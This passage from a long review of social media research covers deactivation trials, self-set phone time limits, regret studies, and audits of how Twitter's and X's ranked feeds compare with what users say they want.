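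Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone to leave the platform, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The median Instagram user would still want to be paid $10. People who don't use TikTok would pay $65 on average for others to leave it. When they are included, the average value of TikTok is −$43, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary from The Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution. That average depends on the mix of people in the sample, almost half of whom did not use TikTok.

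There are three reasons for caution:

- The mass break never took place. The researchers had promised to run it at a university only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there, and they never did. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance at 45% on average, so they took it fairly seriously, and those who thought it likelier did not value Instagram any more highly.
- The first question had no room for negative answers, while the last one went down to −$200. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by assigning −$210 to everyone who wanted no payment to leave alone. The average was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.
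- Answers to a simpler question do not match well. Only 33% of TikTok users said that they would prefer a world without it, although 60% would pay for a month without it at their university. For Instagram the order was reversed, with 57% preferring a world without it. A month on one campus is a different prospect from a permanent change everywhere, but the mismatch suggests that the exact dollar amounts are soft.

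### What other trials have found

Allcott and colleagues compared their 2020 results with seven other trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. All seven estimates were positive, ranging from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in one of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. One of the trials, with 1,955 participants, took place in France during the 2022 presidential election. Its estimated improvement was larger than the one for Facebook in the United States in 2020 and smaller than the one in 2018, so the American results are not obviously peculiar to American politics.

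Reviews that pool larger numbers of trials disagree. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 articles with 5,544 participants and found that well-being improved by 0.17 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.27. A more recent preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, pooled 35 studies with 7,160 participants and found improvements of 0.22 SD for depressive symptoms, 0.19 SD for anxiety and 0.36 SD for well-being, though results varied widely between studies. But *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), which pooled ten studies of complete abstinence with 4,674 participants, found no significant effect on good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction.

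The null result is compatible with a small benefit. Even a single trial of 4,674 people would miss an effect of 0.06 SD almost half the time. The reviews also cover different trials. Burnell and colleagues included studies that asked people to cut down as well as studies that asked them to stop, and people who cut down may keep more of what they like about a platform. But the review found no consistent difference between types of intervention, so this explanation is only a guess.

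The positive averages may be too high. The articles that Burnell and colleagues pooled had about 170 participants each, but a trial needs over 1,000 to detect an effect of 0.17 SD reliably. If small trials are easier to publish when they find a benefit, the average of published trials will exaggerate that benefit. More than 31,000 people completed the 2020 experiments, over four times as many as in the largest of the three reviews, so none of the reviews can include those experiments. For the average adult user, the 2020 figures of 0.04 to 0.06 SD are better estimates.

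The preprint also estimates that a short worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate extrapolates a long way from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and mostly recruited college-age people.

### Demand effects, volunteers and short breaks

Participants know whether they have left the platform, so they may say they feel better if they guess that the researchers expect it. This is called a demand effect, and it is hard to avoid because there is no placebo for deleting an app. In the 2020 experiments, the comparison group was also paid to leave for a week, partly to reduce this effect by putting everyone in what looked like a deactivation study. The three questions about mood were also part of a long survey about politics. Allcott and colleagues think the problem is probably small but do not rule it out. Even with the paid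 week, one group stood to earn $125 more than the other, and the money alone may have cheered some people up.

Few people volunteer for these studies. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users whom Meta invited in 2020, about 0.2% ended up in the main analysis, compared with 0.6% of those invited on Instagram. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair within that group, but people willing to leave for $25 a week may gain more from leaving than people who refuse. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble ordinary users in education, party, race and platform use, though weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

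Bursztyn and colleagues found that 39% of the Instagram users who declined to join their study would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who joined. Volunteers are therefore more negative about Instagram than users who decline, but many in both groups would prefer that it didn't exist.

The last objection is that a few weeks are too short, because the first days may be the worst and short trials would then hide a benefit. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, found some support for this when they reanalysed a 2024 review by Ferguson, who had concluded that the effect of social media on mental health was not distinguishable from zero. Averaging had hidden two opposite effects: breaks of less than a week made people worse off by 0.175 SD, and breaks of a week or more made them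 better off by 0.156 SD.

Other reviews disagree about whether longer breaks help more. In the preprint, longer breaks were associated with larger improvements in depressive symptoms. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern by length, and the review of complete abstinence found no pattern. Trials of different lengths also differ in other ways, which random assignment within each trial doesn't control for.

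A six-week experiment cannot show what happens after a year, when a person may have found other ways to keep in touch or lost contact with people they cared about. It also cannot show what happens when a whole community leaves, because each participant's friends stay. The nearest evidence is a 2022 study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, of what happened when whole student bodies gained access to Facebook. It used the site's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate the effect on students' mental health, which worsened by 0.085 SD. That is about 40% more than the 0.060 SD that individual users gained by leaving in 2020, which fits the idea that other people's use does some of the harm. But Facebook had no news feed when it reached those colleges, so the two figures are for very different products.

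## Do people use apps more than they want to?

Someone who wouldn't leave Instagram may still wish they spent half as long on it. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of tools for limiting screen time, cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their phones and 60% wanted to change their habits. People can say this without acting on it, so a better test is whether they will restrict their own future use when they get the chance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, two of whom also led the Facebook deactivation experiments, ran that test in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They use "addiction" to mean habit combined with lapses of self-control.

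### Paying people to cut down

The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with 1,933 American adults who had Android phones. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these. The researchers call this social media use, although it includes all time spent in a browser and leaves out TikTok.

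The researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to use the six apps less for three weeks. They paid $50 for each hour a day below a benchmark based on the person's earlier use, or $2.50 for every hour given up. These participants used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a drop of 39%. More than a third of their usual time on the apps was therefore worth less than $2.50 an hour to them.

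After the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less during the three paid weeks had left people wanting them less. This fits what economists call a habit, where using something now increases later demand for it.

A habit does not prove that anyone uses an app too much, since someone who practises the piano every day will also want to play more. The paid group may have found other ways to spend an evening, or lost touch with people they used to message. Evidence of overuse has to come from people who would choose to use the app less if they decided in advance.

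### Limits that people set for themselves

The researchers also gave 60% of participants, again chosen at random, a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Some users could then extend the limit immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it.

Suppose the man who argued about the cycle lane limits himself to twenty minutes a day. The limit does nothing if he would have stopped by then anyway, and it gets in his way if he has a good reason to stay longer one evening. It helps him only if he expects to carry on past the point where he now wants to stop. When people choose a limit that will cut their use short, it is therefore a sign that they foresee their own lapses. Setting a limit is also behaviour, so a company that trusts behaviour over surveys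 should take it seriously.

The researchers didn't pay anyone to set limits, but 89% of the people with the feature set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, the feature reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

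The limits people set would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use across all apps, but many users extended their limits when they reached them. Some of those extensions were probably lapses and others sensible exceptions. About half of the time people saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by less.

Participants also slightly underestimated their future use. Those with neither the payment nor the limits used the apps 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. From this gap, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people underestimate the temptation to use the apps by about a quarter. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that users foresee their lapses, which is roughly but not exactly true of these participants.

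### From 24 minutes to 31%

In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers take this as the immediate effect of removing lapses of self-control. But each lapse also strengthens the habit, so a person who stopped lapsing would gradually come to want the apps less. The researchers use the payment experiment to estimate how much less.

After the paid group cut 56 minutes a day in one three-week period, they used 19 fewer minutes a day in the next, so each minute cut led to a further cut of about 0.34 minutes. In the period after that, they used 12 fewer minutes a day. In the model, the 19-minute cut accounts for 6.5 of those minutes (0.34 × 19), and the original 56-minute cut accounts for the other 5.5, or about 0.10 per minute. The effect keeps shrinking by about 70% each period, so one minute less use a day in every past period lowers present use by about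 0.49 minutes a day (0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 + …).

If D is the long-run reduction from removing all lapses, it consists of the immediate effect plus the effect of all the earlier reductions:

D = 24.3 + 0.49 × D

D = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes a day

The claim that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from dividing 48 minutes by the original 153.

### What the 31% depends on

The step that doubles 24 minutes to 48 is the weakest part of the estimate. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment, reaching about 41 minutes a day in the last three weeks. Instead, it shrank to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The experiment measured a 16% reduction,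 and the 31% is a projection of what would happen if people permanently stopped lapsing.

The calculation also assumes that the limits removed every lapse and nothing else. Since people could often extend their limits, some lapses surely remained, which would make the estimate too low. But the surveys asked participants about their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match, which may have pushed some people to cut more than they would have chosen on their own.

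Several other assumptions matter:

- Use responds to price in a straight line, and the effect of past use fades by the same proportion in each period.
- People ignore habit when they decide how much to use an app today. The evidence for this is fairly good. Participants knew three weeks ahead that the payment was coming, and cutting down early would have made it easier to earn, but they made only about 12% of the early cut that a fully forward-looking person would have made.
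- One person's use does not affect another's. If it does, as the TikTok experiment on American campuses suggests, overuse by some people draws in others and the true share is higher.
- What people choose in advance is what they really want, which the two-selves model also takes for granted.

The researchers tried 19 other versions of the calculation, and most gave a larger share. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults also raised the share. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that the data come from the first months of the pandemic, before short videos spread across most platforms.

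Participants vary widely around the average. According to the brief, lapses account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the earlier paper, the share below 10 minutes was 26%.

### Which minutes do people regret?

Time limits show that people want to use apps less, but not which sessions they would cut. For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) followed 17 Android users for a week. When participants opened an app, the study's software asked them why, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated how much they regretted each session, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated 3,946 sessions.

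People regretted their phone use most when they had opened an app with no specific goal. The other purposes, from most to least regretted, were browsing social media, looking for entertainment or information, messaging, and getting things done. In interviews, participants said they felt fine about browsing when they had chosen it as a break, but regretted it when they did it out of habit or to put off work.

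The researchers then had an AI model sort 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by what the person was doing. Participants most regretted viewing recommended posts and reading comments. They regretted viewing recommended posts more than posts from accounts they followed. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they mainly did something else more than 60% of the time, and regretted those sessions slightly more.

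Guo and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar findings. In one, by Lukoff and colleagues, people found phone use less meaningful when they were passing the time out of habit, seeking entertainment or passively browsing social media. In the other, by Cho and colleagues, people regretted using passive features such as the feed more than active ones such as search and messaging. Both findings fit the idea that impulse, rather than a decision, starts or prolongs much of the use people later regret.

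However, none of these comparisons randomly assigned people to a feed or a chat. Someone who opens Instagram to avoid writing an essay might regret any distraction. The screenshot study's sample was also small and highly educated, and being asked "why are you here" every time they opened an app may well have changed how participants used their phones.

### Blocking the internet on phones

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked iPhone users in the United States and Canada to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on other devices. Half started the block immediately, and the other half served as a comparison group before starting two weeks later.

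Of the 467 people who agreed to the block, 266 set it up, and only 119 (25.5%) kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Average phone use in the first group still fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Two weeks after the block ended, it had risen most of the way back, to 265 minutes.

The main analysis includes people who ignored the block if they completed all three surveys. In the first group, subjective well-being improved by 0.46 SD, mental health by 0.57 SD and performance on a test of sustained attention by 0.24 SD. The comparison group did not change significantly over the same two weeks.

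These figures are in different units from the 0.06 SD for leaving Facebook. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of individual changes, which is smaller than the spread of scores across people when scores are fairly steady over time. Their published averages imply that, in the usual units, well-being rose by roughly 0.27 SD more than in the comparison group. That is still more than four times the Facebook figure, though the block removed far more than one app.

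The sample makes the result hard to generalise. At the start, 83% of participants said they were motivated to reduce their phone use, and all knew the study was about smartphones and well-being. The third who did not finish had begun with worse mental health. Expecting to feel better may explain part of the improvement in mood, but is less likely to explain the better scores on the attention test.

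Compliance may have been low because people wanted to keep the block but gave in, or because they discovered that they needed maps, banking and work messages. The participants in *Digital Addiction* kept their limits far more often, but they had chosen those limits themselves and could still use every app. It seems likely that most people who complain about their phones want to use them less rather than stop. A German trial in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* supports this. Four months later, people who had cut their phone use by an hour a day showed larger and more stable improvements than people who had given up their phones for a week, although participants reported their own screen time.

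### The case that most use is wanted

Many people do not think their phone use is a problem. In *Digital Addiction*, 42% of participants said they used their phone the right amount, and 34% were not at all interested in setting limits. Among those who had tried the limits, 42% would not give up any money to keep them. Most participants thought their phone made their life better, while 19% thought it made their life worse.

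People who wanted to reduce their phone use wanted to cut it by 34% on average. Averaged over everyone, that is about 20%. This figure covers all phone use, not just the six apps, but it is closer to the 16% reduction under the limits than to the projected 31%.

Outside experiments, few people limit their own phone use. Only 5% of those who completed the first survey already used an app to do so, even though Android and iOS both have free tools for it. Allcott and colleagues think this is partly because the tools are hidden in settings menus, and most built-in limits are also easy to override. But some people may have looked at the tools and decided that the time they would save wasn't worth the effort.

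A person can overuse an app and still gain a good deal from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that lapses of self-control cost the average participant only about 22 cents a day, because the minutes at stake are worth little to people whether or not they spend them on the app.

Regret is an imperfect guide too. People rate a session hours later, when the fun is over but the work they put off remains, and some may report regret because they think they should feel it. Evening ratings also miss regret about things people didn't do, such as sending a message or continuing to follow a friend. Guo and colleagues, whose study didn't collect ratings of such inactions, note that regret about them tends to grow over the years while regret about actions fades.

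## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

The people who reviewed their screenshots each evening regretted viewing recommended posts more than posts from accounts they followed, but they were rating whole sessions. In a feed audit, researchers collect the individual posts a ranking system shows real users and compare them with what those users would otherwise have seen, or with what they say they want. In a 2023 audit of Twitter, users wanted the ranked feed's posts only slightly more than the newest posts from accounts they followed, and they wanted its political posts less.

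### Anger spreads, but who chose it?

Much of the earlier research looked at what people share. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that referred to the opposing political side, such as a politician's name or a label like "leftist". After they controlled for follower count and other factors, each such word was associated with about 67% more shares, so a post with two of them would get about 2.8 times as many shares as a similar post with none. Words about the account's own side had no significant association with shares on average.

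Moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgement and a feeling, had a weaker link with sharing, at about 10% per word. Brady and colleagues had earlier put the figure at about 20% in Twitter debates on contentious topics, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. Milli and colleagues note that attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. The link between hostility and engagement also depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but immediately after those events, solidarity with one's own side became a significantly better predictor than it had been.

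Rathje and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and they couldn't see who did the sharing. A small number of keen partisans could have done much of it, in which case the totals would be weak evidence of what most readers want.

A count of shares also can't show that a ranking system promotes anger, because users may have chosen to follow angry accounts. If a woman follows twenty campaigners who are furious with the government, her feed will be angry under any ranking. Similarly, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

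Researchers can measure the effect of ranking by comparing a user's feed with everything posted by the accounts they follow. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) did this in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, with French volunteers whose browsers recorded the tweets on their screens. In early 2023, insults, threats and obscenities made up about 2.2% of the tweets published by the followed accounts and about 3.3% of those on participants' screens, a relative increase of 48.7%. The share of tweets with a negative tone was 5.8% higher on screens than among published tweets, and the share of neutral ones was 8.7% lower.

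Toxic tweets drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, which may be why the ranking favoured them. But tweets with the very highest reply rates almost disappeared from participants' feeds, perhaps because Twitter also favoured newer tweets. The volunteers had heard about the project through the press, radio or advertisements and took part on desktop computers, so they may not resemble other users.

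Even this comparison can't show that the ranking went against anyone's wishes. The woman may prefer the campaigners' angry tweets to their dull ones, but she can't follow only the angry ones, so a ranking that picks them out could be choosing the tweets she would have chosen herself. Researchers have to ask her to find out.

### Asking users about each tweet

Milli and colleagues found almost no earlier studies of how well a ranked feed satisfies users' stated preferences. For their own audit in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and covered the screen while it worked. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

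Participants then read the tweets from both feeds, usually about twenty in all, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how far left or right it was, and said whether its author was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

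The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. A positive number means that the ranked feed scored higher.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
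| Out-group animosity in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD for the author's anger and 0.37 SD for the reader's. Readers might misjudge an author's mood, so Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4, an AI model, the questions about the tweets themselves and got broadly the same pattern.

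The researchers predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Both preference results are small. Participants could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no". If these are scored as 1, 0 and −1, then 0.06 SD is at most 0.06 points, which is equivalent to six tweets in a hundred moving up one step, for example from "indifferent" to "yes". The result for political tweets is equivalent to at most eighteen in a hundred moving down one step.

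The gain of 0.06 SD is still surprisingly small. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, so if stated preferences matched behaviour, users should have clearly preferred it in the survey too. The ranked feed could also draw on tweets from across the platform and a long record of each user's engagement, while the chronological feed just showed the latest tweets.

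But users preferred the ranked feed overall, even though they liked its political tweets less. It probably did better on other subjects, so it may suit someone who uses Twitter mainly for football or jokes.

### What people think platforms should promote

Users' dislike of the political tweets fits what Americans say about social media in general. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which US adults believed that platforms amplify negative, emotionally charged and hostile content but should not. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from those that an ideal feed would put first.

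Those young adults thought about the balance of views across a whole feed, and partly about what other people ought to see. A question about what platforms should promote therefore measures more than personal taste. Someone might want Twitter to stop spreading insults and still enjoy reading them. Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring preferences about one's own feed by asking participants what they wanted to be shown when they used Twitter. But the participants gave quick answers about some twenty tweets in a row, so their stated preferences are only a rough guide to what they would want on reflection.

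### A feed made of wanted tweets

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets as 1, 0 or −1 and kept the ten highest-scoring, breaking ties at random.

The people who wrote the tweets in the new feed, and those who read them, were less angry, sad and anxious, and happier, than those in Twitter's ranked feed. The new feed's political tweets were also less partisan and less hostile. Some of the improvement in readers' feelings was almost inevitable, because each reader gave two ratings moments apart, one of their own mood and one of how much they wanted to see the tweet, and people seldom ask for more of what has just upset them.

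The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side. The tweets it showed were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. If the twenty tweets shown to a Democrat included one that mocked Democrats and one that mocked Republicans, the new feed would tend to drop the first and keep the second. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

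In the Twitter simulation, ranking by users' considered answers produced a more one-sided feed than ranking by engagement. This complicates the theory of Agan and colleagues that ranking systems pick up prejudice from people's snap reactions. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case slowing people down would not make them want to hear from their opponents.

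The result may also reflect which tweets were available. The simulation drew from only about twenty, and Twitter had selected about half of those for engagement. Users may be open to civil tweets from the other side that rarely appeared in that pool.

How the researchers broke ties also changed the outcome. Suppose a user answers "yes" to six tweets, "indifferent" to eight and "no" to six. The new feed takes the six "yes" tweets and fills its four remaining places from the eight the user was indifferent to. When the researchers filled those places with the least hostile tweets instead of picking at random, the feed contained much less hostility to the other side, and users did not see more tweets from their own side than in Twitter's two feeds.

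### The sample and the moment

The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole, and more of them were Democrats. In the audit, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey.

The political lean matters because Twitter's ranking at the time made right-leaning accounts more visible, whichever party the user supported, as Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found when they re-analysed the same feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. That advantage disappeared when they controlled for how agitating an account's tweets were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, had replied to it or retweeted it. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, Musk's own account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179.

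Efstratiou and colleagues classify 76.7% of the full sample as left-leaning. Some of the dislike of the ranked feed's political tweets may therefore have come from left-leaning users who saw more right-leaning accounts than they had chosen to follow. The −0.18 SD result could differ with a more conservative sample or in another year. The increase in partisanship and hostility is more robust, since it held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately.

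The audit also looked at each feed at a single moment. Over time, ranking affects the chronological feed too, because people follow accounts they found through the ranked feed and writers learn what kind of tweet does well. Both effects would make the feeds more alike, so the audit may understate what ranking has done. It may also overstate the effect on readers' feelings about the other side, because readers reported those feelings right after each tweet and may have felt differently an hour later.

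### Likes, reposts and replies on X

Researchers can also ask people what they care about in life, rather than asking about particular posts. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. The participants matched the population in ethnicity, gender and party, and reported how much they cared about 19 values, including tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. An AI model then labelled the values each post expressed.

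X offers a Following feed of posts from accounts the user follows and a ranked feed called For You. Epstein and colleagues estimated whether expressing each value made a post from a followed account more or less likely to be promoted in For You. Limiting the analysis to followed accounts again controls for whom people follow.

They then compared each participant's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking from these estimates. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the average correlation with participants' own rankings.

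| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values promoted in For You | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all users, the correlation between how much a value mattered to them and how much For You promoted it was −0.15. By a standard approximation, if two of the 19 values were picked at random, the one that matters more to a user would also be the one expressed more often by the accounts they follow in about 60% of cases. For You would favour that value in about 45% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, so its ranking leans slightly against users' values.

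The For You feed tended to promote posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. This is compatible with a 2026 experiment, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), in which X's algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts.

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain the mismatch. The man in the cycle-lane quarrel would probably like and repost things he agrees with, and reply to the stranger's post because he objects to it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but in the ranking code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If replies had that weight and every other interaction counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. A system that learned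 mostly from replies would show the man more posts he objects to, and his replies to those would lead it to show him still more.

Users in the study mainly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, and likes and reposts made up more than 90% of the interactions. Only replies departed from this pattern, and their link to users' values was close to zero on average, slightly negative for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. These published figures don't support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Stanford HAI helped fund the study.

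### How strong is the case against replies?

The evidence about replies is thin. The analysis of users' own engagement covers 961 interactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65, divided between two parties and across 19 values. The study was also observational, so it did not test whether changing the weight of a reply would change the feed. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a popular article about the research, calls the heavy weight on replies the "smoking gun". In the paper, Epstein and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent with this explanation, and they call for causal tests.

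There is more evidence for the difference between the parties. In a second, preregistered study, the correlation between users' values and what For You promoted was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the ranking was roughly neutral for Republicans. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein suggests that X may carry more right-wing content or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with, but he doesn't claim to know the reason.

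People may like a feed that doesn't match their values. Someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to read about football. Participants thought that For You matched their values slightly, when on average it conflicted with them, so many of them had not noticed a problem. However, people's values do seem to be related to what they want to see. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose which values they wanted in their feeds, the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order in their engagement-based feeds.

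X did not comment on the study, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, posted on 18 August 2026, the day after the paper came out, that the finding was "no longer true". Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes part of his post. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing users more of it. He added that in July X had multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

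Bier was in a position to know, and his account supports the researchers' explanation. His claim about the size of the improvement is harder to assess because he published no data to support it. The Engadget reporter's own feed still seemed full of ragebait, but that is one person's impression.

In the earlier example with invented posts, the stranger's post about the cycle lane beat the friend's holiday photograph by 0.54 to 0.20. If a change like X's raised the weight of a reply to a friend from 10 to 150, the photograph would score 1 × 0.10 + 150 × 0.01 = 1.60 and rank first. But an angry reply would still count as much as a friendly one, so if the man's brother had written the post about the cycle lane, the higher weight would apply to the angry replies to that post too.

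## What changes when a feed's ranking is changed?

X's former head of product claimed that a new ranking weight had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave outsiders no comparison group for checking the claim. Researchers create one by changing the feed for some randomly chosen users and leaving it unchanged for others. Such changes have cut the time people spend on the platform by as much as a fifth, but satisfaction, well-being and political attitudes have mostly moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations, or by too little to detect.

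### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

The chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and showed people more politics on both. But Facebook users also saw fewer slurs, less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends. The feed did not detectably change what people knew about politics, how divided they were on the issues, or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other).

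In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues kept the feed's ranking but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users during the same election. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

Twitter's chronological holdout group has run for much longer. *Ranking by engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), an essay by an economist who has worked for large platforms, reports that the group covers 1% of users. A 2022 analysis found that these users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, and that the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets in their feeds was about 8% higher.

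### Why a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for what users want

A 20% fall in time spent could mean that people liked the new feed less, or that it gave them fewer reasons to stay on impulse. An internal Facebook test from February 2018 supports the first explanation. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that a researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Those users hid 50% more posts, a deliberate sign of displeasure. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there.

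Techdirt also reports that these users scrolled through the News Feed for longer, looking for something interesting, and saw more advertisements as a result. Cunningham and colleagues describe what seems to be the same test, and report that time spent on Facebook was down by 3% after ten days and still falling. Both could be true if people searched the feed for longer but used the rest of Facebook less. A company that judged the test by its first week of advertising revenue would have preferred the test feed, even though users were hiding posts from it.

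Chronological order doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. Suppose a man follows his sister, who posts once a week, and a news outlet that posts forty times a day. His chronological feed holds 280 posts from the outlet for each one from his sister, a ratio he never chose. He may prefer a ranked feed to this one, but the chronological feed is a very weak alternative, and the ranked feed could still be far from what he wants.

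Switching off the ranking removes more than the predictions of engagement. Facebook's ranked feed also demoted clickbait and untrustworthy sources, so the 70% rise may come from losing those filters and doesn't show that predicting clicks steers people towards reliable news. Many of the "chronological" feeds kept some quality filters, so these experiments compare two combinations of ordering and filtering.

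### Hiding toxic posts

A more informative test changes one kind of content and leaves the rest of the feed alone. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic (rude, disrespectful or hostile) posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The sample was 742 people, according to *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers. In a 2023 draft, the researchers classified 6.6% of the content on participants' screens as toxic.

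People who no longer saw these posts spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts also became less toxic.

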